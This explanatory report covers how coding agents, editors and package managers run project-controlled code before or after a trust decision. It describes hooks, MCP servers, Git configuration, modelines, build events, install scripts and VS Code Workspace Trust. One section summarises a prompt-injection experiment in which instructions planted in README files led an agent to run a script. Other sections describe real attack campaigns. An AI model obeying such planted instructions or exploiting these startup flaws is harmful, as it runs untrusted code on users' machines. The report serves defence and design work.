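# Code that runs before the trust decision: startup and workspace initialization flaws in coding agents

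## How a coding agent starts in a project, and where the order can go wrong

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out programming tasks. The user describes a change, and the agent plans it, edits files, runs commands and tests the result. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. When a user opens a project, and before they type anything, the agent looks for settings, runs other programs to learn about the project, and may start helper programs named in the project's files. During this sequence, most agents ask whether the user trusts the project. The answer, given then or remembered from last time, is the trust decision, and it determines whether the project may run code on the machine. If the project's files can influence a step that comes before this decision, the project could run code before the user has decided whether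 to trust it.

Developers routinely open strangers' projects. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) gives the examples of a take-home exercise for a job interview, an open-source project with a bug, and a sample application from a new vendor.

### The parts involved

Most projects are kept in a repository, a folder whose history is recorded by the program Git. Cloning a repository copies its files and history to another machine. Git keeps the settings for each copy, its local configuration, in a hidden directory named .git inside the folder. An ordinary clone does not copy this configuration, but sharing the whole folder, for instance as an archive, does.

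*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a coding agent as a language model plus a harness, the conventional program that runs the model in a loop. The model produces text, including requests to run commands. The harness reads the settings, starts the processes and asks the user questions, and at startup it can do all of this without the model.

Project configuration means settings files stored inside a project. Anyone who can change the project can change them. They can hold permission rules, environment variables (named values that programs inherit when they start) and the commands for helper programs. Many projects also carry context files, which *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) describes as text files of conventions and constraints that the tool reads before a task. Teams commit all these files so that everyone who clones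 the repository gets the same behavior. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,660 public repositories with an assembled agent setup and found MCP configuration in 1,063 and hook or settings components in 533. Their search favored repositories that advertise agent tooling, so these proportions are a poor guide to software at large.

A hook is a command that a tool runs automatically at a set event. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists more than thirty events for Claude Code, including the start of a session, and a project can include its own hooks. Developers use hooks for tasks such as formatting code after each edit, because a hook runs every time and doesn't depend on the model to start it.

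An MCP server is a program or service that gives an agent tools, such as a package registry search, through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Some MCP servers are remote, but a local one is a process that the agent starts on the user's machine. *TrustFall*, an analysis by the security firm Adversa AI, stresses that a local server runs with the user's full privileges. The server's code executes when it starts, before the agent calls any tool.

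The same setting can appear in several places, and its scope (project, user or administrator) determines which value applies. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* ranks the administrator's settings highest and the user's general settings lowest, below the project's shared file. OpenAI's *Config basics* also ranks a trusted project's file above the user's own. This order suits a team that wants a project to behave the same way for everyone, but it also means a stranger's project file can override the user's preferences.

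A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses a process can access. Permissions are a separate layer, the harness's own rules about which actions need approval. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When it is on, it covers shell commands and the processes they start, but Anthropic's list of what it covers does not include hooks or MCP servers, the two things most likely to start on their own.

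A headless run is an agent session with no one at the terminal, as on a build server. Nobody can answer a prompt there, so the tool's designers have to choose the answer in advance. Claude Code never shows its trust dialog in a headless run, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) it loads the project's MCP servers without asking. Anthropic warns that turning hooks off in the user's general settings is not enough for these runs, because the project's settings take precedence and can turn them back on. Gemini CLI is stricter, according to Google's *Trusted Folders*, but only if the user has enabled its trust feature, which is off by default. A headless run in an untrusted folder then stops with an error unless someone has set it to skip the check.

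### A typical startup

Tools differ in the details, and the same tool changes from version to version, but a startup usually involves seven steps.

The program finds the project root, the folder where the project begins, to determine which settings files belong to the project and which remembered answer to the trust question applies. Claude Code ties trust to the top folder of the Git repository, so accepting once covers every subfolder except a nested repository. Outside a repository, it uses the folder where the user started it. Through its layout, the project influences whether the folder counts as a repository and where the top of that repository is.

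The agent reads its settings next. Reading a settings file does no harm by itself, but acting on its contents is risky because later steps then run under values the project supplied. Codex loads none of a project's configuration layer until the user trusts the project. Claude Code immediately applies project rules that forbid actions, since they can only restrict, but waits for the user's acceptance before applying rules that allow actions.

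Then the program queries Git to learn the state of the repository. Datadog Security Labs observed that Claude Code does some of this during startup, without waiting for the model. These queries can be risky because the local Git configuration can name programs for Git to run, and Git has hooks of its own. Anthropic gives Git's hooks as the reason Claude Code asks before it moves to another directory and runs Git there. The order also matters for a user's private settings file for a project. The file should normally take effect immediately, but if the repository tracks it, the repository's author may have written it. Claude Code needs Git to check whether the file is tracked, and running Git is itself risky. Claude Code therefore holds the file's rules back and runs Git only once the user has trusted the folder.

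The program also sends the user's access key to the model provider, the company that serves the model. If project configuration can change the address the key is sent to, somebody else can receive it even if no project code has run. Check Point, a security firm, found a flaw of this kind in Claude Code.

The project influences what the trust prompt shows and, in a badly designed tool, whether it appears at all. Gemini CLI scans the folder before showing its dialog, which lists the commands, hooks, MCP servers and changed settings it found and warns about settings that turn off the sandbox or approve tools automatically. The dialog in Vibe, Mistral AI's agent, lists the files but does not analyze them. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Vibe all store the answer in the user's home directory, outside the project.

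After the user accepts the trust prompt, the program starts hooks and MCP servers. The project fully controls what runs at this step because it names the command. Some tools ask the user again at this point. Codex asks the user to review a project's hooks, and Claude Code has a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers.

The program accepts the first user prompt only after this. From then on, the model reads the project's files, and the text in them can influence it.

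### Four failures

The clearest failure is pre-trust execution, in which code that the project controls runs before the user has decided whether to trust the project. This can happen when the agent runs a Git query too early or starts a helper while the trust dialog is still on the screen. The code runs even if the user then declines. Sending the access key to an address supplied by the project before the user decides is the same ordering mistake, although no project code runs.

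Even when the steps run in the right order, they can fail if a file in the project supplies the answer to the question, because the user may then never be asked. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* states that since version 2.1.196, Claude Code has ignored a repository's approval of its own MCP servers until the user trusts the folder. Anthropic explains that before version 2.1.257, a project's settings file could also select the mode that skips permission prompts, which cover single actions rather than the whole project. Now only the user or an administrator can select that mode.

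Unexpected execution after acceptance is harder to judge. After the user accepts, project code runs before the first user prompt, while the user believes nothing has started. Datadog's tests concern this period. The tool has followed its own rule, so the disagreement is about whether the user understood acceptance as letting the agent work in the folder or as letting the folder run programs immediately.

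The last failure is stale trust, an approval that still applies after the files it was given for have changed. Gemini CLI asks once per folder, so a later update from the repository can add a hook that was not there when the user accepted. In Claude Code, such a change can take effect without a restart, because the tool watches its settings files and applies most edits, including edits to hooks, to the running session. The code that runs can also change when no file in the project does. Kapner and colleagues found that 24.5% of the setups with MCP configuration named a package without pinning its version, so the same line can fetch different code later.

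Security engineers call this last pattern time-of-check to time-of-use. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalog of software weaknesses, defines it as a flaw in which a product checks the state of a resource before using it, but the state can change in between and invalidate the check. In MITRE's classic example, a program with administrator rights checks whether a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces the file with a link to another file that the user has no right to touch, so the program opens that file instead.

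For a coding agent, the trust decision is the check, running the project's code is the use, and the folder's path corresponds to the file name. MITRE classes the weakness as a race condition, in which an attacker usually has to act within a brief interval between the check and the use. The main difference here is that a remembered trust decision can leave that interval open for months. One of MITRE's remedies is to check the resource again, and Codex does something similar for hooks. It stores a hash, a short fingerprint, of each hook's definition and skips a changed hook until the user has reviewed it. Datadog Security Labs notes that the hash does not cover the script the definition points to.

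Agents have the same weakness in other parts of their work. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studied it in language-model agents generally. One of its countermeasures rewrites the user's request so that the agent checks the current state immediately before acting.

### The same steps in two orders

Suppose a user opens a folder from a stranger, planning to decline the trust prompt. The table simplifies startup to five steps and shows them in two different orders.

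| Place | Unsafe order | What the untrusted project controls | Safe order | What the untrusted project controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apply project configuration | The values under which every later step runs | Show the trust prompt | The names and settings on display |
| 2 | Query Git | Which programs Git starts | Apply project configuration | Nothing, unless the user accepts |
| 3 | Start hooks and MCP servers | The commands themselves | Query Git | Nothing, unless the user accepts |
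| 4 | Show the trust prompt | Possibly whether it appears | Start hooks and MCP servers | Nothing, unless the user accepts |
| 5 | Accept the first user prompt | Text that the model reads | Accept the first user prompt | Text that the model reads |

In the unsafe order, the user can't decline until the fourth step, after the project has had three chances to run code. In the safe order, declining leads to restricted mode, where the user can read the project but its code does not run automatically. Gemini CLI's restricted mode ignores the project's settings and environment files, connects to no MCP servers and asks before every tool call. The agent can skip the Git query, which is called gating, or run it with known dangerous settings overridden, which is called sanitizing. IBM's *Workspace trust* describes the safe order for the company's coding agent, Bob, which asks about trust before loading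 any project-specific configuration.

Asking for trust before running any project code prevents pre-trust execution. It also stops a project from influencing the trust prompt, but only if the saved answer and every setting that could suppress the prompt come from outside the project. Reordering does not fix the other two failures. If the user accepts at the first step, the agent still runs the project's hooks and starts its servers at the fourth, before the user types anything, and the acceptance still applies after the project's files change.

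### The difference from prompt injection

Anthropic describes prompt injection as an attacker's attempt to override an AI assistant's instructions with malicious text. A repository can contain such text in a README file or a code comment, but the text has no effect until a model reads and follows it.

Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, measured both conditions. They planted an instruction to run a harmless script in 100 open-source repositories and asked an agent, running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, to explain each codebase. The rate of success is a product:

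attack success = share of sessions in which the agent opens the file × share of those in which it obeys

With the instruction at the top of the README, the agent opened the file in 92.1% of sessions on the least modular repositories and followed the instruction in 47.6% of those, so the attack succeeded in 44.0% of sessions. On the most modular repositories, it succeeded in 26.5%. In a separate test, a security notice in the project's context file cut the attack's success rate from 25.7% to 10.2%. These rates come from one model and one kind of request, but they show that the attack depends on how the model responds to text it reads. The experiment also begins after the user has trusted the folder.

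Neither factor appears in a startup flaw. The harness starts the hook, the server or Git every time a project is opened and the conditions are met, even if the model receives no input. A model that recognized every malicious instruction would not help, because the harness runs the command without involving it. The fix therefore belongs in the harness, which can refuse to run a command regardless of the surrounding text. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* similarly explains that Claude Code enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt or context file change only what the model tries to do.

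## Editors and build tools that ran project files on opening, up to 2021

Editors and build tools had this weakness long before coding agents existed. They read files that came with a project, and some of those files could start programs. Public reports of such flaws date back to at least 2002. The cases differ in what triggered the code, from opening a single text file to building a whole project, and in what the user had agreed to before it ran.

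### Settings inside text files

Vim is a text editor that many programmers use in a terminal. A file can include a modeline, a line near its start or end that sets editor options such as text width, so that everyone who edits the file gets the same layout. Vim applies the modeline as it opens the file, without asking the user.

INCIBE's *CVE-2002-1377* (2002) describes an early flaw in Vim's modelines. (CVE is a public catalog of software vulnerabilities.) Vim 6.0 and 6.1 did not restrict what modelines could do, so a malicious file could run commands as soon as someone edited it. The demonstration used the mail program Mutt, which opens an external editor.

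By 2019 Vim defended against malicious modelines by evaluating some of their options in a sandbox, as SC Magazine's *Vim and Neovim developers fix RCE flaw caused by failed sandbox check* reported. This sandbox is a mode inside the editor that blocks dangerous commands, not an operating-system sandbox like those coding agents use. Vim still applies the file's settings immediately, so the defense amounts to sanitizing them. It fails if it misses even one option or command.

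McCoy (2016), in *vim/neovim*, announced CVE-2016-1248, in which Vim did not validate the values of a few options and its own scripts later built commands from them. CVE-2019-12735 followed in 2019. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2019-12735*, one Vim command did not check whether it was running in the sandbox, and the fix added the check. NVD's *CVE-2019-12735* lists Vim 8.1.1365 and version 0.3.6 of Neovim, a related editor, as the first safe versions. Neither fix added a prompt for the user, and modelines stayed on by default except for users running Vim with administrator rights.

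Vim still had flaws of this kind in 2026. *Vim tabpanel modeline escape affects Vim < 9.2.0272* (Brabandt, 2026) described one that required the victim only to open a file. A newer option lacked the flag that should have kept it out of ordinary modelines, and a built-in function skipped the sandbox check. A week later, GCVE's *CVE-2026-34982* (2026) recorded the same two mistakes in three other options and another function. By then someone had suggested switching modelines off, and Brabandt, who maintains Vim, replied that it was "probably time to disable this by default".

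The eventual change was milder. In Vim's *Modelines cause too many issues* (2026), the maintainer proposed keeping modelines but accepting only options from a fixed list, and Vim soon added such a list, active by default. The first complaints were about convenience. In *modelinestrict is too strict and hardcoded*, Landry found that a harmless folding option in an existing file had stopped working, and asked for a list that users could edit. A fixed list is still the safer design, because any option the developers overlook stays blocked.

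The Emacs editor has a similar feature called file-local variables, which lets a file set the command that compiles it or the character encoding it uses. As GNU Emacs' *Specifying File Variables* explains, a file can also contain an "eval" entry, an expression in Emacs's own programming language that the editor evaluates. GNU Emacs' *File Local Variables* warns that, without protection, visiting a file "could take over your Emacs".

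Emacs made the same change much earlier. An older edition of the GNU Emacs manual describes a list of forbidden names. Emacs did not set any variable whose name ended in "-hook", "-command" or one of several other suffixes, and it normally asked for confirmation before evaluating an "eval" entry. Emacs now automatically sets only values it recognizes as safe and prompts the user about the rest. Users can also configure it to ignore the unsafe values, or all values, without prompting.

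Emacs therefore had the order right, because it asks the user before taking the risky step. It also avoids one form of stale trust. When the user accepts certain values, Emacs remembers them as safe, so it asks again if a file later acquires a different risky value. But the user has to judge individual settings, and few people can tell from a variable's name what it might do.

### Visual Studio projects sent to security researchers

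Opening the file was enough in the text editor cases, but the victim had to take one more step in a case involving Visual Studio, Microsoft's development environment for large programs. Visual Studio project files list the source code and describe how to compile it. They can also contain build events, which are commands that run at set points in a build. Developers use them for chores such as copying files into place.

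Weidemann (2021) reported on 25 January in *New campaign targeting security researchers* that attackers had used build events against people who study software vulnerabilities. Google's Threat Analysis Group, Weidemann's team, attributed the campaign to a government-backed entity based in North Korea. The attackers set up a research blog and several Twitter accounts to pose as fellow researchers. They then asked a target to collaborate on a vulnerability and sent a Visual Studio project containing source code for exploiting the vulnerability and a malicious library that a build event would run.

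Microsoft published its own analysis the same week. It traced the attackers' efforts to build a reputation back to mid-2020 and counted about 2,000 followers across their accounts. Microsoft found that the command was in the project file as a pre-build event, so it ran before compilation. The malicious library's name made it look like an ordinary Visual Studio database file.

This attack used a documented Visual Studio feature rather than a bug. The feature ran as documented, after the user had chosen to build. But a researcher who builds a project expects the compiler to translate source code, and may not know that the project can also run its own commands. Datadog's tests of coding agents raise a similar question about what a user has agreed to.

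Microsoft advised building untrusted projects in an isolated environment such as a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can discard. The Stack reported that one target, security firm owner Alejandro Caceres, had opened a backdoored project in a virtual machine and suffered no real harm. This precaution limits the damage but does not change when Visual Studio runs a project's code.

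Outflank's *Attacking Visual Studio for Initial Access* (2023) found that opening a specially crafted project file could compromise the user, even if they never built the project. It also found that attackers used build events far more than any other method.

### Package install scripts

Developers run strangers' code most routinely when they install packages, which are reusable pieces of software. A package manager downloads a project's dependencies, meaning the packages it needs and the packages those need in turn. npm, the default package manager for the JavaScript platform Node.js, lets package authors include install scripts, which are commands that run during installation. According to npm's *Package install scripts vulnerability*, these scripts are meant to set up configuration and compile components for the user's machine.

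For most of npm's history, when a user installed a package, npm also ran any install scripts in that package and its dependencies. It did not list the scripts or ask for approval, and the user had often never heard of the packages they came from.

CERT Coordination Center's *npm fails to restrict the actions of malicious npm packages* (2016), based on a report by Sam Saccone, warned that npm install scripts could support a worm, a program that spreads by itself. This was possible because projects accepted new versions of their dependencies by default, developers stayed logged in to npm, and nearly everyone used the same central registry. A malicious install script could use a developer's login to add itself to that developer's packages and publish them as minor updates. Other people would then fetch the updates and run the script the next time they installed their dependencies.

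npm had known since January 2016 and decided to leave the feature on. It judged that install scripts were worth more than the risk of a worm. It also argued that any measure short of switching them off would mean predicting what an arbitrary script will do, a problem that computer scientists know has no general solution. npm relied instead on its ability to halt publishing and withdraw infected packages, and it pointed worried users to a setting that disables the scripts. Finally, it noted that a malicious package can still act when the developer's program uses it.

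That last point is true, but it does not justify running the code at installation. A developer can read or scan a package's code after installing it and before using it, and some installed packages never run at all. An install script runs before the developer has that chance. The argument about prediction is also weaker than it looks, because a package manager can ask the developer which packages may run scripts without having to judge what the scripts do.

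In January 2025, version 10 of pnpm, an alternative to the package manager npm that uses the same registry, stopped running dependencies' install scripts by default. pnpm (2025) described the old behavior as trusting "the entire dependency tree to execute arbitrary code". Gooding (2025), in *pnpm 10.0.0 Blocks Lifecycle Scripts by Default*, reported that the change started a debate about compatibility because some packages don't work until their scripts have run.

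Even with the new default, pnpm versions before 10.26.0 let dependencies from Git repositories run certain scripts while pnpm was fetching them, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-69264* (2026). Kochan's *pnpm 11.0* lists further defaults from 2026, including a stricter setting for build scripts and a one-day wait before pnpm accepts a newly published version. The wait gives others time to notice a malicious release.

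npm followed in July 2026, ten years after the CERT warning. GitHub, which runs npm, had by then called install scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", in words that The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026) quoted. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that version 12 runs a dependency's install scripts only if the project explicitly allows them. The rule includes the compilation step that npm used to start for some packages even when they declared no script.

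Version 12 also does not fetch dependencies from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses by default. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that the Git restriction was added because settings inside a Git dependency could change which program npm ran as Git, even when the user had disabled scripts.

Socket explains that npm skips an unapproved script, prints a warning and finishes the installation, unless the user has chosen a stricter setting. According to npm's documentation, an approval normally covers only the version the developer reviewed, so a new release needs a new approval. The entries in Kochan's pnpm examples, by contrast, name packages without versions, so an old approval can more easily apply to a release the developer has not reviewed.

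These defaults protect a project from its dependencies, but a user who installs an unfamiliar project's dependencies still has to trust the project. Both tools keep the list of approvals in the project's own files so that a team can share it, which means that whoever wrote the project also wrote the list. According to Stephane Robert's blog, npm 12 blocks only the dependencies' scripts, and the project's own scripts still run.

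Project configuration can also do harm during installation without running any code. pnpm used to fill in environment variables in registry settings that came from the repository, but changed this in 2026 because a malicious repository could use it to steal secrets. Attackers can also still run code when install scripts are disabled. The Hacker News reported on two npm packages from May 2026 that avoided install scripts and hid their code in an editor task set to start when someone opened the folder.

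### The ESLint extension

VS Code, Microsoft's widely used code editor, is a separate program from Visual Studio and gets most of its features from extensions. One of the most popular extensions connects it to ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript code for mistakes and departures from a team's style. According to Microsoft's *VS Code ESLint extension*, the extension uses the copy of ESLint in the opened folder and looks elsewhere on the machine only if the folder has none. Each project therefore gets the version its team chose.

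Lightrun's *General Discussion on Workspace Trust Feature* reproduces a public discussion in which VS Code's developers used the ESLint extension as their example. The extension loads the ESLint module from the current folder and executes code from it, so a repository with a corrupt module can exploit a feature that is working as intended. The user only had to open the folder to look at some code, and neither VS Code nor the extension required further confirmation.

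OpenCVE's *CVE-2020-1481* (2020) describes a July 2020 flaw in the ESLint extension that let an attacker run code when the extension checked source code after the user opened a project. Version 2.1.7 added a dialog that asked the user before running ESLint. Version 2.1.10 changed how users approve the ESLint library and, according to Microsoft's release notes, also addressed CVE-2021-27081. GCVE's *CVE-2021-27081* (2021) dates that flaw's disclosure to 9 March 2021 and classes it as remote code execution, but gives no mechanism. The flaw probably involved the approval step, since the same release changed it.

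After the rework, when the extension first encountered a project's copy of ESLint, it left the library unloaded and showed in the status bar that the library was blocked, instead of interrupting the user. It then waited for the user to approve or refuse. This gating applied only to ESLint.

### One prompt for each feature

The ESLint dialog was typical of how Microsoft handled such flaws before mid-2021. *Workspace Trust* (Dias, 2021), a post by a member of the VS Code team, says that whenever someone reported a new way for a project to run code, the developers added a permission prompt for it. Dias calls this a game of "Whack-a-Mole" and a losing battle. The extension for Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix text with runnable code, warned users that a notebook could contain JavaScript. The ESLint prompt was the first that users had to answer before continuing.

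One reason is that each prompt covered only a danger that someone had already found. A plugin for TSLint, a similar checker for the TypeScript language, loaded code from the opened folder in the same way. The plugin's *Changelog* (2022) records that its developers fixed this in November 2020 with a separate opt-in. Kaspersky lists ESLint's flaw in March 2021 alongside remote code execution flaws in VS Code extensions for Java, remote development and quantum computing. Each extension's developers had to recognize the problem and write a fix themselves.

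The number of confirmation prompts also grew within a single extension, ESLint. Even after users could approve the ESLint library, a project could still supply two settings that affected what ran. One chose the Node.js program that runs ESLint, and the other gave ESLint's location. Version 2.1.17 therefore asked users to confirm those settings too. The next release warned some users to move one of them, because the new confirmation had revealed a folder setup in which that setting was in the wrong place.

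For the user, the number of possible questions grows as a product:

possible questions = projects opened × features that can run project code

Someone with 20 projects and five such features could face 100 prompts. Dias notes that the prompts also differed slightly and that no answer applied to the whole project. A user's refusal to let ESLint run did not apply to the Java extension, although both would have run code from the same author.

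The ESLint extension's dialog had an "Allow Everywhere" button that reduced the number of prompts by approving in advance the code in folders the user had not yet opened, including folders from strangers. Microsoft removed the dialog in version 2.1.22, when the extension adopted Workspace Trust, VS Code's single prompt about whether to trust the whole folder.

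## The first workspace trust prompts, 2021

In 2021 the makers of three development environments announced prompts that covered a whole project instead of a single feature. JetBrains added one to IntelliJ IDEA in March, and VS Code added Workspace Trust in its May release, version 1.57. In August Microsoft announced a similar redesign for Visual Studio 2022.

### One question about the authors

The first time a user opened a folder in VS Code 1.57, a dialog blocked the window and asked whether they trusted the people who wrote the files in it. If the user answered yes, VS Code and its extensions worked normally, and VS Code added the folder to a list so it would not ask again. If the user answered no, VS Code opened the folder in restricted mode.

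The question is about authors because, as Dias explains, VS Code can't tell whether code is malicious, where it came from or whether the user means to work on it. The user usually knows at least where it came from, which is enough to decide about an employer's repository. Knowing the source helps less with a take-home exercise from an unfamiliar company, where the user has to read the code before they can judge its authors.

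Restricted mode exists for that case and is meant to ensure that no project code runs automatically before the user says yes. Microsoft's roadmap, which Visual Studio Magazine quoted in July 2021, set the goal of letting people clone and read a repository "without any unauthorized code execution". The release notes, Microsoft's *May 2021 (version 1.57)* (2021), say more cautiously that restricted mode "tries to prevent" such execution. The caution was justified, since Git commands that ran before the prompt soon offered a way around it.

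The same notes credit Workspace Trust with addressing a cataloged flaw, CVE-2021-34529.

### What restricted mode disables

In 2021 VS Code's restricted mode disabled or limited tasks, debugging, project settings and extensions. A task is a command, defined in the project's own files, that VS Code can run, for example to compile the project. If the user tries to start the debugger, run a task or even list the available tasks in restricted mode, VS Code first prompts them to trust the folder.

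VS Code is more selective about project settings. It ignores those that could do harm, such as the path to a program, and applies the rest. This works only if the developers have marked every dangerous setting. Vim's modeline defenses had the same weakness.

Microsoft has since added the terminal and AI agents to the list. VS Code asks for trust before it opens a terminal. Microsoft explains that a shell (the program that interprets typed commands) can run code from the folder it starts in. Users who have configured their shell not to run such code can allow terminals in restricted mode.

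VS Code does not run agents in an untrusted folder, because of what Microsoft describes as the risk of prompt injection from the project's files. The same rule applies in its separate Agents window, which shares the trust decision with the editor. The trust decision in VS Code therefore controls when the model may start reading the project as well as when project code may run. Gemini CLI lets its agent work in an untrusted folder in restricted mode.

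Restricted mode offers no protection against a malicious extension, which can ignore it because extensions run with the same privileges as VS Code itself. Workspace Trust is meant to guard against malicious projects, and it relies on extensions to respect restricted mode.

### How extensions declare themselves safe

Most extensions come from other developers, and Microsoft could not review them all before the release. It asked each extension's developers to declare how the extension should behave in an untrusted folder. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust Extension Guide* describes three possible declarations:

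- An extension with full support runs as usual, because nothing it does depends on trusting the project.
- An extension with limited support runs, but its developers must switch off the risky features until the user trusts the folder.
- An extension with no support stays off until then.

If an extension's developers declare nothing, VS Code treats the extension as unsupported and disables it in untrusted folders. Extensions that contain no code of their own, such as color themes, keep working. The scattered prompts had no such default, so before 2021 an extension ran in hostile projects even if its developers had never considered them.

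The guide also lists questions for developers, such as whether their extension treats anything in the project as code, as the ESLint extension does, and whether a project can change a setting that affects what the extension runs. Developers can list such settings in the declaration, and VS Code then gives the extension only the user's own values until the user trusts the folder. VS Code's built-in PHP extension uses limited support in this way because one of its settings names the program that checks PHP code.

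VS Code cannot verify a declaration, so an extension whose developer wrongly declares full support can again let a workspace run code before the user trusts it. Users can also override the declaration for an individual extension. Microsoft offers this for useful extensions that nobody maintains, but warns that the developers may have had a good reason to keep them off in untrusted workspaces.

### Trusting a parent folder

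For the user with 20 projects, one decision per folder cuts the possible prompts from 100 to 20. Trusting a parent folder also covers every folder inside it, so if all 20 projects are under one parent, the user answers only once.

The original dialog had a checkbox for this. Dias explains that in interviews, and in the team's own use, most people kept their code in one main folder that they considered trustworthy. He kept his employer's repositories in a trusted folder and everything else in an untrusted one, where he decided case by case what to trust.

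Under this arrangement, a repository's location on disk determines whether VS Code trusts it, so users must remember to keep strangers' code outside the trusted folder. If they clone it into that folder out of habit, VS Code trusts it fully and shows no prompt. Because the project inherits trust from its parent folder, they can't withdraw trust from it alone while the parent remains trusted.

Microsoft later found that people were also trusting parent folders by accident. The page for managing trust had a "Trust Parent" button beside a similar-looking "Trust" button. According to Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.126* (2026), this made it easy to trust more folders than intended, so the company removed the "Trust Parent" button in June 2026. Users can still add a parent folder to the list by typing its path.

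### When to ask

The blocking dialog was unpopular from the start. Microsoft's team had wanted to avoid another interruption like the ESLint dialog, so its early versions opened every new folder in restricted mode, marked this with small icons, and prompted users about trust only when a feature needed it.

In Microsoft's tests, people ignored the notification and missed the icons, and very few granted trust that way. Participants in user studies saw that features were missing, assumed they had broken something and spent their time trying to fix it. Dias writes that the team therefore decided to ask whether to trust a folder as soon as the user opened it. The team accepted the disruption and tried to make the dialog powerful enough that people would rarely see it again.

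Many users still saw the prompt often. On 28 October 2021, dillonhafer (2021), a developer with a personal blog, counted 213 projects on one machine, most of which had been open in VS Code for years before the feature existed. The developer wrote that the prompt was "simply training me to continually click" yes. Worse, VS Code then recorded each click as a considered decision, although the user had only wanted to open some files.

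The developer could have trusted all 213 projects at once by trusting their parent folder, so the count overstates how many prompts were unavoidable. But the developer evidently hadn't used that option, and the objection is still a good one. A prompt that appears mostly for a person's own old projects gets them used to accepting and rarely gives them a reason to refuse, and a stranger's project produces the same dialog. The post is one person's account and does not measure how often people accept without reading.

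Microsoft first responded with small changes in *June 2021 (version 1.58)* (2021), which added a shortcut to the trust settings and let users hide the banner that marks restricted mode. Users could also turn off Workspace Trust entirely, and Cursor, an AI code editor derived from VS Code, later shipped with it off.

The blog post recommended the safer option of setting the startup prompt to "never", which leaves Workspace Trust on. VS Code then skips the dialog and opens unfamiliar folders in restricted mode, and the user can trust them later from the banner. Dias had said he used the same setting.

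In June 2026 Microsoft changed the default so that new folders open in restricted mode with a banner across the top. Users who want the old dialog have to turn it back on. Microsoft said it made the change because users had to answer the dialog before they could look at the folder's contents.

The current design is close to the one that failed in testing before 2021. The banner is more visible than the early icons, and developers have had five years to learn what restricted mode is, so the old results may no longer apply. But people may still think the editor is broken, or click the banner as automatically as they once clicked the dialog. A user who ignores the banner now stays protected, whereas the 2021 dialog forced people to choose, often with no basis for the choice.

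### IntelliJ IDEA and Visual Studio

JetBrains had a more basic reason to ask early. IntelliJ IDEA, a development environment used mainly for Java, needs a model of a project's structure before it can offer most of its features. JetBrains' *IntelliJ IDEA 2020.3.3 Is Available* (2021) explains that common build tools produce this model by running code. A Gradle build script, for example, is itself a program, and it can download and run plugins from locations that the project specifies. Opening a project could therefore run its author's code. JetBrains cited the recent attacks on security researchers through Visual Studio projects as evidence that the risk was real.

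IntelliJ IDEA now runs no project code until it has checked whether the user trusts the project or its location. If the user trusts neither, it offers a choice of safe mode or full trust. Safe mode disables more features than VS Code's restricted mode does for many languages, because even error highlighting stops working without the project model. JetBrains also warned that safe mode covers only the editor. A user who opens a project in safe mode and then runs Gradle in a terminal takes the same risk as before.

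JetBrains' current help page, *Project security*, adds the option of not opening the project at all. It also lists more features that safe mode turns off, including database connections and all support for version control systems such as Git. Disabling Git support is a severe restriction, but it removes a group of commands that an editor might otherwise run in an untrusted folder.

JetBrains lets users trust whole locations too, and recommended doing so for the directory where they normally create projects, so that warnings would appear only when something was unusual. In 2021 it advised against adding the root of the disk, because that would disable all warnings. The current page mentions that adding the home directory disables the warnings, but does not advise against it. For many developers, the home directory contains every project they open.

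Visual Studio had the longest history with such prompts. According to Microsoft's *Improving developer security with Visual Studio 2022* (2021), the 2002 version warned about projects from locations the user had not trusted. The 2015 version extended the warning to other files using the Mark of the Web, a tag that Windows attaches to files from the internet. Programs applied the tag inconsistently, and Microsoft acknowledged that this had caused problems.

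The plan for 2022 was to let users trust a folder, a repository or everything from one repository owner, and to let companies limit their staff to an approved list. Microsoft intended to turn the prompt on by default in the next preview and promised a restricted mode for reading untrusted code.

Microsoft's *Configure trust settings for files and folders* now describes weaker settings. By default, Visual Studio still warns only when it finds the Mark of the Web, so a project that arrives without the tag opens without a warning. Users can turn on a setting that requires a trust decision for everything. The guide describes trusted folders but doesn't mention a restricted mode, so users must either trust the content or not open it. Once a user has set up the trust options, Visual Studio automatically trusts projects they create in it, which avoids some of the needless prompts that irritated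 VS Code's users.

### After the user says yes

None of these designs protects a user who has trusted a malicious project. In VS Code, accepting the trust prompt once lifts every restriction on the editor and all its extensions. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026) reports a team member's argument that people who trusted a folder could still be exposed even if automatic tasks were off by default.

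Extensions are one reason. *UntrustIDE*, a study by Lin, Koishybayev and colleagues presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2024, measured how many of them a hostile project could exploit. In January 2023 the researchers collected all 43,436 extensions on Microsoft's marketplace, of which 25,402 contained code. They used CodeQL, a tool for searching programs for patterns, to trace data through each one.

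The method, called taint analysis, looks for a path from a source that an attacker might control to an operation that could do damage. The team defined four sources: project settings, files, network responses and requests to a web server run by the extension. The three dangerous operations were running a shell command, executing text as JavaScript and writing to a file. The team searched for each of the 12 combinations of source and operation.

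An extension may block an attack by checking or changing the data along the way, so the researchers inspected candidate paths by hand and tried to exploit them. They confirmed that an attacker could run code through 21 extensions, which together had more than six million installations. In all 21, the malicious data came from the project the user had opened, through its settings in 13 cases and through files the extension read in the other eight.

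One extension, with 5.1 million installations, accounts for most of the six million total. The count of 21 is probably too low, because the searches found 389 extensions in which a project setting could reach a shell command, but the researchers inspected only the 27 most widely installed and confirmed flaws in seven. They concluded that such flaws were not pervasive but affected a great many people.

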